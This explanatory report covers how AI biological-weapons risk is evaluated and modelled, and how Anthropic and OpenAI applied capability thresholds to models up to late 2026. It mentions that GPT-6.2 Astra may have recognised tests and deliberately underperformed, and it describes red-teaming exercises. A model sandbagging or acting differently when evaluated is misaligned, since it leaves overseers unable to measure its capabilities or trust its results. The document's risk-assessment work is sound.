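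*Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, reports that plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company. That is a substantial improvement, but if one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, the typical plan would still not work. The trend matters more than the current level, because the same rate of improvement over a few more models would bring the average close to zero.

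No one has yet published a repeat of the Active Site trial with models from 2026. When Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the trial that November, they still described testing more advanced models as future work. The best laboratory evidence therefore comes from models that developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because specialised biology tools were already making fewer errors than the general models in the trial. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want Anthropic to run more of its evaluations with people, and to develop new ones with other organisations.

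### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics think that even a perfect repeat of the trial would test the wrong people, because it would test novices. A trained biologist knows what to ask a model, can spot a bad answer, and already has the manual skills. Such a person may need help with only one or two problems, while a beginner needs help with nearly everything, so a model will probably become dangerous in trained hands well before it does in untrained ones. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial before strengthening their safeguards, they may act years too late. The critics also point to the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI blamed on a professional scientist.

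Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 million adults with no training in biology and 200,000 with a doctorate in it, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt mass murder. That gives 200 untrained attackers and 0.2 trained ones. The untrained group would then cause more successful attacks unless a trained attacker were at least 1,000 times as likely to succeed.

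A thousandfold difference is quite possible while novices' chance of completing a whole weapon is close to zero. The reply becomes persuasive only once models give novices a real chance, and the critics argue that this will happen late. Trials with trained people are therefore the better early warning. Trials with novices are still necessary because they would show when the number of people able to attack was about to grow very quickly. Developers' thresholds require both kinds of evidence anyway, since they cover novices and known weapons separately from experts and new weapons.

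The evidence on trained people is thin and comes almost entirely from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, though critics would expect the larger gain among experts. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience of biology changed how much the models helped on one of their tasks, but all their participants were close to being beginners, so this result is weak evidence about experts.

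There is some evidence from outside controlled trials that experts, like novices, get less help from AI in the laboratory than at the computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work. If so, inexperience can't fully explain the novices' results. However, the finding concerns ordinary research, and a small improvement in a very capable person's work could matter more than a large one in a beginner's.

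A laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run. METR's article explains that experts are more difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that studying dangerous work with people who could do it requires closer oversight. Experts also vary much more than beginners do, so in a small trial one group could easily end up with the better scientists by chance.

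Researchers could reduce that last problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Every participant would do two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, and half would start with the model. This would avoid having to match a postdoctoral researcher who has three years of experience to a professor who has twenty. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design for their ten participants from outside the sciences. The design has problems in a laboratory, because two tasks there are rarely equally hard and people who learn something from a model on the first task will still know it on the second.

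## How are test results turned into estimates of risk?

A test score measures what a model can do, and company safety frameworks also define their thresholds by capability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is only the source of a risk.

A basic estimate of the risk itself needs three quantities:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

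AI's contribution to risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempts a certain attack once every ten years, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1 death a year. A model that doubles the chance of success raises this to two deaths a year. If the model also doubles the number of attempts, the total is four, three more than without the model. An estimate based on a trial that measured only the chance of success would include just one of those three additional deaths.

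### From a scenario to a number

Engineers have made calculations like this for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method suits AI less well, because it assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail, and general-purpose models have too many uses for that. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on the best current method. The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless tells developers to use "state of the art" methods, without defining the term.

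Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, propose six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represent the danger, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of getting through each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
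4. Choose evidence about the model, such as a benchmark score, that ought to track how much it helps.
5. Ask experts how much each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total.

Step five relies on expert judgement to connect the test results to the risk. Step six uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

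SaferAI developed the method on computer crime, where records of past attacks provide a starting point. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how nine security experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario. Expert time is scarce even in this field, so the researchers experimented with language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, and one expert checked the results for implausible values.

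### A model of attacks by lone individuals

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI applies similar reasoning to one biological danger, an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It considers only attacks by an individual, or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation.

The model estimates how many people could make a virus by multiplying the number of people with the relevant education and money by the share of them who could do the laboratory work and the share who could manage everything else without being stopped. Righetti then multiplies this estimate by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

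The report then estimates what would happen if AI crossed two assumed thresholds. The first is a gain of 10 percentage points among science graduates in laboratory trials, which Righetti proposed as a warning sign. The second is reached if a study finds that models help graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The estimates assume no new safeguards. Brackets give 90% intervals.

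| | Baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly able people are not biologists with doctorates, and Righetti thinks these non-specialists are less likely to try. The scenario also doubles the share of non-specialists who would try, because an attack that looks achievable may attract more people. Without that doubling, the report's central values give a rise in the chance of an epidemic of between four and five times.

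These figures describe a hypothetical model, since the models in Active Site's trial did not come close to a 10-point gain. The effect of any such gain also depends on how long would-be attackers keep trying. Righetti assumes that about a third of those who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. A model that helped only the most persistent people would therefore add much less risk than one that produced quick results.

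Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk, since it leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents. A more severe scenario adds AI or other technology that helps identify a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because each epidemic would kill many more people.

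### Why the medians do not multiply

The report estimates that an epidemic would cause a mean of 2.5 million deaths. Multiplying this by the 0.15% baseline chance gives 3,750 deaths a year. The published figure is lower, at 2,000, because it is a median, the middle value of the simulated results.

The mean and median can be far apart when a distribution is lopsided. Righetti models the deaths in an epidemic with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and gives a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million. The median is then 1 million, but the mean is about 2.7 million because a few enormous epidemics raise it. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is much closer to the published figure than the result using the mean.

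The medians for separate groups do not add up to the median for all of them either. The report divides people into biologists with doctorates, other science graduates and everybody else. The median chances of an attack by the three groups sum to 0.5% a year, but the published median for all of them together is 1%. This can happen even with two groups, each equally likely to make 1, 2 or 12 attempts a century. The median for each group is 2, so the medians sum to 4. But the median for their combined number of attempts is 13, because at least one group makes 12 attempts in five of the nine equally likely combinations.

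This matters for decisions because "expected deaths" normally means the mean. If the simulated totals are also roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and more than 50,000 with both thresholds crossed. The headline figures therefore describe the middle of the range fairly well but understate the average harm.

### The assumptions that matter most

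The intervals are wide mainly because nobody knows how many people would try or how bad the worst epidemics would be. For biologists with doctorates, Righetti's interval runs from 0.03 to 3 people per million each year, a hundredfold range. The report estimates willingness partly from past attacks, which probably overstates it, and partly from surveys of extreme beliefs, which probably understates it.

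The history of natural epidemics provides better data on deaths, but the average depends heavily on how analysts treat the largest epidemics. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

Changing one assumption at a time can make the risk estimate look more stable than it is. If 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work and everything else stayed at baseline, the model would still give fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If instead one graduate in a million attempted an attack each year, it would give fewer than 33,000. With both changes, the estimate passes 100,000. Uplift trials can measure the change in ability, but not whether AI makes people more willing to attack. Some of Righetti's reviewers thought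 any adjustment for willingness was too speculative.

Multiplying the average pass rates for each stage can also make an attack look less likely than it is. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average pass rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. In fact, 41% of attackers would pass both stages, because most of those who pass the first are skilled. Righetti warned the reviewers about this mistake and asked them to estimate the final risk separately, in addition to each quantity.

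### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft in spring 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with both thresholds crossed, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. Their median estimate of expected deaths per year was 2,000 at baseline and 8,000 (interval 550 to 250,000) with both thresholds crossed.

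The similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read Righetti's numbers and reasoning before giving their own. A larger survey is more independent, because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters had seen neither. On the closest comparable question, their median estimate again rose about sevenfold, from 0.3% to about 2% a year. Their answers may have been higher because that question also covered laboratory accidents.

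The medians also hide strong disagreement. For some quantities, one reviewer's 90% interval did not overlap with another's. Among the six experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled between the two scenarios, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The middle answer to each question can come from a different person, so none of the six may have held that combination of views.

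### Comparing the estimate with a stated limit

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a financial threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, which Righetti's summary treats as $100 billion. To compare deaths with this threshold, the report uses a value of about $8.75 million per death, which US agencies use when deciding how much to spend on preventing one. The 12,000 extra deaths a year in the central estimate therefore come to $105 billion.

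The conclusion depends on the estimate and the dollar value used. Righetti also lists a value of $3 million, based on data from poorer as well as richer countries.

| Extra expected deaths a year | At $8.75 million each | At $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000, from Righetti's medians | $105 billion | $36 billion |
| 6,000, from the reviewers' medians | $53 billion | $18 billion |

Only one of the four results exceeds $100 billion, and it is still less than "hundreds of billions" taken literally. Both estimates do exceed OpenAI's other limit of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Righetti's interval for the financial harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, which is too wide to show whether a model would cross the financial limit.

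OpenAI's definition also seems to describe the size of a disaster, whereas Righetti calculates a yearly average. A limit on probability would be easier to apply. Murray and colleagues give an example from aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If OpenAI named a yearly chance of an epidemic that it would not exceed, anyone could compare it with the 1.05%.

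Righetti concludes that the estimated risk calls for "action, but not overreaction", and recommends targeted safeguards that preserve AI's benefits for medicine. Righetti compares these safeguards to making seatbelts compulsory instead of banning cars.

### One minimum threshold for every company

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to use expected harm to set a minimum threshold that every company could share, though companies could still adopt stricter ones. Converting the wording of each company's threshold into expected harm would make the thresholds comparable and give outside auditors something to check.

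The calculation includes a multiplier for how widely a company releases the model. Ordinary public access through the company's servers counts as 1, and in the paper's example for cyberattacks, publishing the weights counts as 2. Safety filters reduce the multiplier to between 0.45 and 0.60. Restricting access to vetted users reduces it to 0.001 for unskilled criminals but only to 0.09 for state hackers, who are better at posing as legitimate customers. Internal use counts as nearly zero.

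The multiplier explicitly includes release decisions in the risk estimate. If public access to a model added 100 expected deaths a year, the same model with published weights would add 200. But the values are the researchers' own guesses and apply only to cyberattacks. A yearly multiplier also doesn't reflect that a company can withdraw public access but can't recall published weights.

For cyberattacks, the paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. The $1 billion figure comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, while nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch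 and use the figure only as a rough guide.

Their proposed cyber threshold does not depend on those dollar figures. A model reaches it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, within a fixed computing budget, often enough that the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. This requirement is meant to prevent a model from passing on one lucky run, but with the chosen type of interval, even one success puts the lower end above zero. Two models from April 2026 had already passed, with two and six completions in ten attempts.

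In biology, Anterola and colleagues decided that there was too little evidence for a defensible number. They wanted a test that still distinguishes between the best models, that several companies accept, and that covers the whole path to an attack. No existing test does all three. Experts have also not used a method shared across companies to publish estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of that path.

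The paper describes a possible biological threshold for use once those estimates exist. A model would cross it if simulations showed at least a one-in-ten chance that the model multiplied an attacker's overall chance of success by a preset factor, such as two. The model would have to help with the stages that hold attackers back most, because help with stages that are already easy would change little. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates in connection with the EU's AI Act.

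Righetti produced a numerical estimate from much the same evidence, but for a different purpose. An interval that spans a factor of 100 can help someone think through a policy, but it is a poor basis for a rule that a company could dispute whenever the rule delayed a release.

### Can anyone put a number on terrorism?

Some researchers doubt that these methods suit terrorism at all. Machines of one type fail at fairly steady rates, but terrorists change tactics when defences improve, and their motives shift with events. Righetti cites a long debate that includes the US National Academies and JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and says that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

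Nobody can check the estimates properly either. As Anterola and colleagues explain, records of real cyberattacks can correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable check. More years of observation would help very little. At Righetti's baseline of a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, about 99% of decades would pass without one. At seven times that risk, or 1.05% a year, about 90% still would, so a decade without an epidemic would be little evidence for the lower figure.

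Murray and colleagues argue that a number is at least easier to prove wrong than a claim that risk has risen "significantly". That advantage is small when an estimate might take centuries to test. A better argument for using numbers is that threshold decisions imply one anyway, and Anterola and colleagues present their calculation as a way to express it.

Suppose safeguards for a model would cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure) and prevent half of the deaths it would otherwise add. At $8.75 million per death prevented, rejecting the safeguards makes sense only if the model would add fewer than about 230 expected deaths a year. If an average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, that equals an added chance of an epidemic of about one in 11,000 a year. A company that calls the risk unquantifiable and rejects the safeguards is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

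A very rough estimate is enough for this decision. A model that crossed both of Righetti's thresholds would raise the annual chance of an epidemic by about 1 percentage point, with an interval of 0.1 to 10. The bottom of that interval is still about 11 times the break-even point. If the safeguards cost $100 billion, the break-even point would be about 0.9 percentage points, which is so close to the estimate itself that the estimate would be little help in deciding.

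The reply does not make the estimates more accurate, and the interval is itself a judgement that could be wrong. One compromise, which Murray and colleagues note other researchers have proposed, is to report risk in broad bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. Bands would discourage readers from treating 1.05% as a measurement, and would lose very little information because the intervals are already so wide.

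## What have developers decided about their own models?

Developers have to decide how to treat each model they finish, even though nobody can estimate these risks precisely. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold, which concerns novices and known weapons, and an upper one, which concerns experts and novel weapons. Since May 2025, when they could not tell whether a model had reached the lower threshold, they have assumed that it had. Over the same period, they have concluded that their models fall short of the upper threshold, even when Anthropic admitted to some doubt.

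### The first precautionary decisions

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic protected under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. The company had not established that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to for every earlier Claude model. One reason was its planning trial, in which the gain was too large to dismiss but the groups were too small to prove much. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the new protections.

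Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and use data from a person's other accounts. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry while stating that "we do not have definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The High level is defined by that kind of help, so OpenAI applied the safeguards without having shown that the model met the definition. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, in nearly the same words.

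Google also used its alert thresholds to act early. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, with extra safeguards after the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. That November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical level.

### What "cannot rule out" means

The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model without stronger safeguards. Similarly, medicines regulators don't have to prove that a new drug is harmful, because the company has to show that it is safe enough to sell.

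Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that adds safeguards unless the chance is below 5% will add them, while one that waits until the chance is above 50% will not. The two developers interpret the evidence the same way and differ only in whether they would rather add safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary or leave out ones that turn out to be needed.

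The better rule depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss from leaving them off when they were needed. The expected cost of adding them needlessly is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected loss from leaving them off is *p* × *L*. Safeguards are worth having if

*p > C ÷ (C + L).*

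If the loss would be 19 times the cost, a developer should add safeguards whenever *p* is above 5%. These numbers are invented because no developer has published its own. This reasoning supports a low standard of evidence at the lower threshold, where the main safeguards are filters that the company can adjust later. For example, Anthropic loosened the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filters still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

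At the upper threshold the loss would be greater, which by itself would justify acting on even weaker evidence. But the response could also cost far more, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at that level. If the loss were ten times as large and the response a hundred times as expensive, the break-even chance would rise from 5% to about 34%. A developer can therefore reasonably require stronger evidence before taking the most drastic step, but the formula gives no reason to delay cheaper steps until that evidence arrives.

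The "cannot rule out" standard also reduces the need to find out what a model can do. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold for known weapons. It treated the model as having passed mainly because the model was generally more capable than earlier models it had already treated that way. Once the protections for a threshold are in place, the company says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it.

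That is a sensible use of evaluators' time, but it makes the rating less informative. A model that barely helps novices and one that helps them enormously would both count as reaching the lower threshold. Anthropic believes its protections keep the risk of catastrophe from known weapons low, "but still not negligible". It is hard to tell from the rating how much of that remaining risk comes from the model and how much from possible failures of the protections.

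### Two meanings of "Critical"

OpenAI rates each kind of danger separately. It rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, High in biology and chemistry and Critical, one level higher, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the Critical rating means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

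| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |

OpenAI decided on the High rating for biology and chemistry using four sets of written questions about laboratory problems, red-teaming, and earlier laboratory studies. For three of the question sets, the threshold for concern is roughly the score that the top fifth of experts achieved. For the tacit knowledge set, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

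| Question set | Mark for concern | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the marks outright and a third only after the adjustment. The adjustment deliberately assumes the worst, but a milder assumption gives the same result. Astra's scores on the 60 tacit knowledge questions correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the mark. The refused questions could have been harder than the rest, in which case this estimate is too high.

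Astra fell short on the remaining set even with every refusal counted in its favour. OpenAI still concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High, even though it suspects that two of the three sets with passing scores have become too easy to be useful.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, in which the model has to predict the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four. It came closest on Dyno Therapeutics' gene therapy task, scoring 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. On a test about the function of a human protein, Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cutoff was 0.60.

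Failing all four tests is better evidence of safety than failing one would be, but the pass marks are less well established. Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI set their pass marks provisionally after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The company says setting them is difficult and expects to change them. None of the tests involves designing a threat, so OpenAI has to infer from weak results on related tasks that the model would also be weak at that. This inference is reasonable while scores are low, but it will be much harder to know what to conclude from a model that passes two of the four tests.

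### Anthropic and novel weapons

The wording of Anthropic's upper threshold, which covers novel weapons, became a problem before any model came close to the capability that worried the company. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic noted that many models already met the threshold as literally written. It rewrote the threshold in May 2026 so that a model now has to be able to stand in for one of a few leading specialists. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' policy-tracking database, records that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification.

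The change may well have brought the text closer to what Anthropic had always meant. But if many models met the old text and Anthropic counted none of them as crossing the threshold, it was judging them by what it meant, so an outsider could not have predicted its decisions from the published text.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the newly worded threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that, without its safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the wording of the February 2026 threshold, but Anthropic didn't specify how destructive a weapon it had in mind, so the model might have fallen short of that threshold too. Still, Anthropic's assessment implies that a model can give significant help to a capable group while remaining below the present threshold.

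Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. It found modest gains over the previous models but thought four weaknesses would prevent Mythos 5.1 from replacing a rare expert. The model was poor at coming up with new ideas, had weak strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical matters, and made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch.

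The last weakness is the most persuasive. The threshold concerns a team that lacks a leading specialist, and a model is a poor substitute if the team needs a specialist to check the model's work. Red-teamers saw that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried the errors into their plans. The argument is weaker for a team whose own scientists can catch most of the mistakes, and a well-funded group might be able to assemble such a team.

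Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5, and some rated it lower. For the first time, Anthropic also asked scientists from its own fellowship programme to play the attacker. The model contributed a good deal to their plans, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to rely on their own knowledge to ask useful questions. However, red-teamers mostly used the altered version of the model, which Anthropic suspects exaggerated the model's weaknesses. Any such exaggeration matters especially because the decision rests on those weaknesses.

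Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it also treated as having reached the lower threshold but not the upper one. Anthropic explained that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses it considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. Under this approach, a model can improve at many things without changing its classification, as long as it stays bad at one thing an attacker must be able to do.

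### The newest models

Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, is the latest model that Anthropic has judged to be below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's reasons are similar to those for Mythos 5.1. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, it says the model is highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as a tendency to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, as having strong biology safeguards.

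Participants in Anthropic's exercise also reported significant practical problems, some of which came from the software around the model. Anthropic can fix such problems without training a new model, so the results may understate what the same model could do a few months later with better tools.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and thinks most decisions of this kind have been good, but objects to the method of gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". If somebody finds a way around the models' characteristic failures, the models could suddenly become much more useful to an attacker, and Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give any warning. A developer could partly answer the criticism by recruiting more people to look for such workarounds before each release, although it could never be sure that they had tried everything.

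OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Mythos 5.2 and again rated it High for biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new model's scores were slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's on the tests for the High level and slightly higher overall on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model belongs at Critical in biology but is "not so confident" that it doesn't.

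One reason for that doubt is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, so it might have deliberately underperformed. There is no evidence that it did so in the biology tests. The possibility still weakens the case for "not Critical" more than the case for High, because for High OpenAI already assumes that the model could have done better than it did.

OpenAI also tried several new kinds of test, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, and was tested on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to develop new computational methods, and graders scored their novelty separately from their accuracy. In a third, it had to carry out several simulated weeks of harmless laboratory work without human direction. These tests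 come closer than a quiz does to measuring the abilities described in the Critical level. However, they are exploratory, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result in the simulated laboratory would be worrying.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of the model without safeguards would produce dangerous ideas without being asked for them. It kept the details secret because publishing them could draw attention to such ideas. Turner quotes the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

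This is useful evidence from qualified people, but there were only two of them, and OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts. The exercise was meant to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge at an early stage of planning. The Critical level depends partly on how much a model helps experts, who would ask more precise questions and could build on an incomplete answer. A poor result with simple prompts therefore leaves some doubt about what an expert could get from the model.

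SecureBio independently examined GPT-6.2 Astra, receiving access on October 26 and delivering its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in biological capabilities. This supports OpenAI's decision to leave the rating unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the rating was right, since a comparison with earlier models depends on the judgements about those models being correct.

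### How much rests on expert judgement

The outside reviewers who examined the Mythos 5.1 decision in September 2026 accepted its conclusion but objected that it depended too heavily on subjective, time-consuming work by a few experts. They also expected this approach to become less workable. If models improve faster and companies have less time to test each one, an exercise that takes specialists many days to run and grade may be out of date by the time it ends. The problem is worse for powerful models that a company uses internally before release, because the risk begins before testing is usually finished.

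As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had added no new automated tests for novel weapons since late May. The reviewers called for faster tests focused on whatever would most hinder an attacker, and thought current evaluations would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

Anthropic has a good reason for relying on experts. Those who assessed Mythos 5.1 noticed that it was overconfident, kept returning to the same idea and could not tell important details from trivial ones. None of Anthropic's automated tests directly measures these failings, so someone who looked only at the model's high scores might have concluded that it was close to replacing a specialist. In this case, expert judgement made the model look less dangerous than its scores did.

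Nobody can easily check such a judgement. Two groups of experts might disagree about whether a model's strategic judgement is poor, and the developer chooses which experts to ask. The reviewers proposed consulting more experts and letting outsiders examine the unpublished data, which would help while still relying on expert judgement.

Anthropic can also reply that a mistaken verdict would have done less harm than critics fear, because it did not treat its verdict as certain. It gave the public version of Mythos 5.1 the expanded safeguards it had used for the previous model, which restrict dual-use biological research, and it did the same for Opus 5.5. It had already begun to do much of what it promises at the threshold for novel weapons, so deciding that the threshold had been crossed might have changed less in practice than the threshold's importance suggests.

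That is a fair defence of the decisions so far, but the company chose to add safeguards that the threshold did not require. A developer under more commercial pressure could reach the same conclusion, leave out those safeguards and still be following its policy.

### Are upper thresholds biased towards "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay prompted by the Mythos 5 decision, argues that the thresholds themselves lead to this kind of verdict. It would be deeply unethical for a developer to test whether its model can help someone through the whole process of making a novel biological weapon, so all the available evidence is indirect, such as knowledge, planning or success at one part of the work. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or uncertain part to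 conclude that it hasn't.

Suppose a model must be good enough at five separate tasks to replace a specialist, and evaluators are 80% confident that it is good enough at each. If the five are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all of them is only about 33% (0.8⁵). The evaluators should then conclude that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, even though it probably meets each requirement. In reality, performance on the five tasks would tend to improve together, so the true figure would be higher than 33%, but still below 80%.

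The verdict in this example is reasonable because the model probably has not crossed the threshold, but it would be a mistake to treat a one-in-three chance as zero. A 33% chance would be far more than enough to trigger a response under the "cannot rule out" standard, but under a standard that requires a probable crossing, the same evidence triggers no response unless the developer volunteers one. According to the essay, this can happen without bad faith.

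OpenAI has shown that a company can apply the more cautious standard to an upper threshold. In 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it strengthened its internal security once it had determined that Astra might reach that level. It has made no such announcement about biology. One reason may be that evaluators can get fairly direct evidence in cybersecurity by letting a model attack a simulated network from beginning to end. If so, a model is more likely to trigger an upper threshold in a field where complete tests are possible, regardless of which field poses the greater danger.

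### The case for levels in between

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the upper thresholds and adding warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial or how often a person has to correct the model. The developer would decide in advance which results would trigger which protections. Evidence that one obstacle had become much smaller would count in favour of acting, and a developer that did not want to act would have to explain why. The essay's author does not claim the expertise to say where the levels should be.

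Anthropic's published results suggest how a threshold set in advance might work. Its graders estimated that reproducing the work of participants who used Opus 5.5 would take 8.4 working days without the model, compared with 15 for Mythos 5.2. If the company had committed to take some further step at ten days, only Mythos 5.2 would have triggered it. Outsiders would have known what either result would lead to before Anthropic announced it.

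Nobody knows whether ten days is a sensible warning level in this example, and the figures are graders' estimates from exercises that may not have been equally hard. A developer that writes its own warning levels could set them above what it expects its next model to reach. If the levels were too low, every new model would exceed them and staff would learn to ignore them, which has more or less happened with the scores that Anthropic calls notable.

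A warning level can tolerate more error than an upper threshold, though, because the response to it can be smaller. By the break-even formula, a step that imposes little burden is worth taking even at a low probability of danger. If a single upper threshold triggers every step, a developer reluctant to halt its work has a reason to delay concluding that a model has reached it, which also delays the lighter steps. Separate levels would remove that reason to delay the lighter steps.

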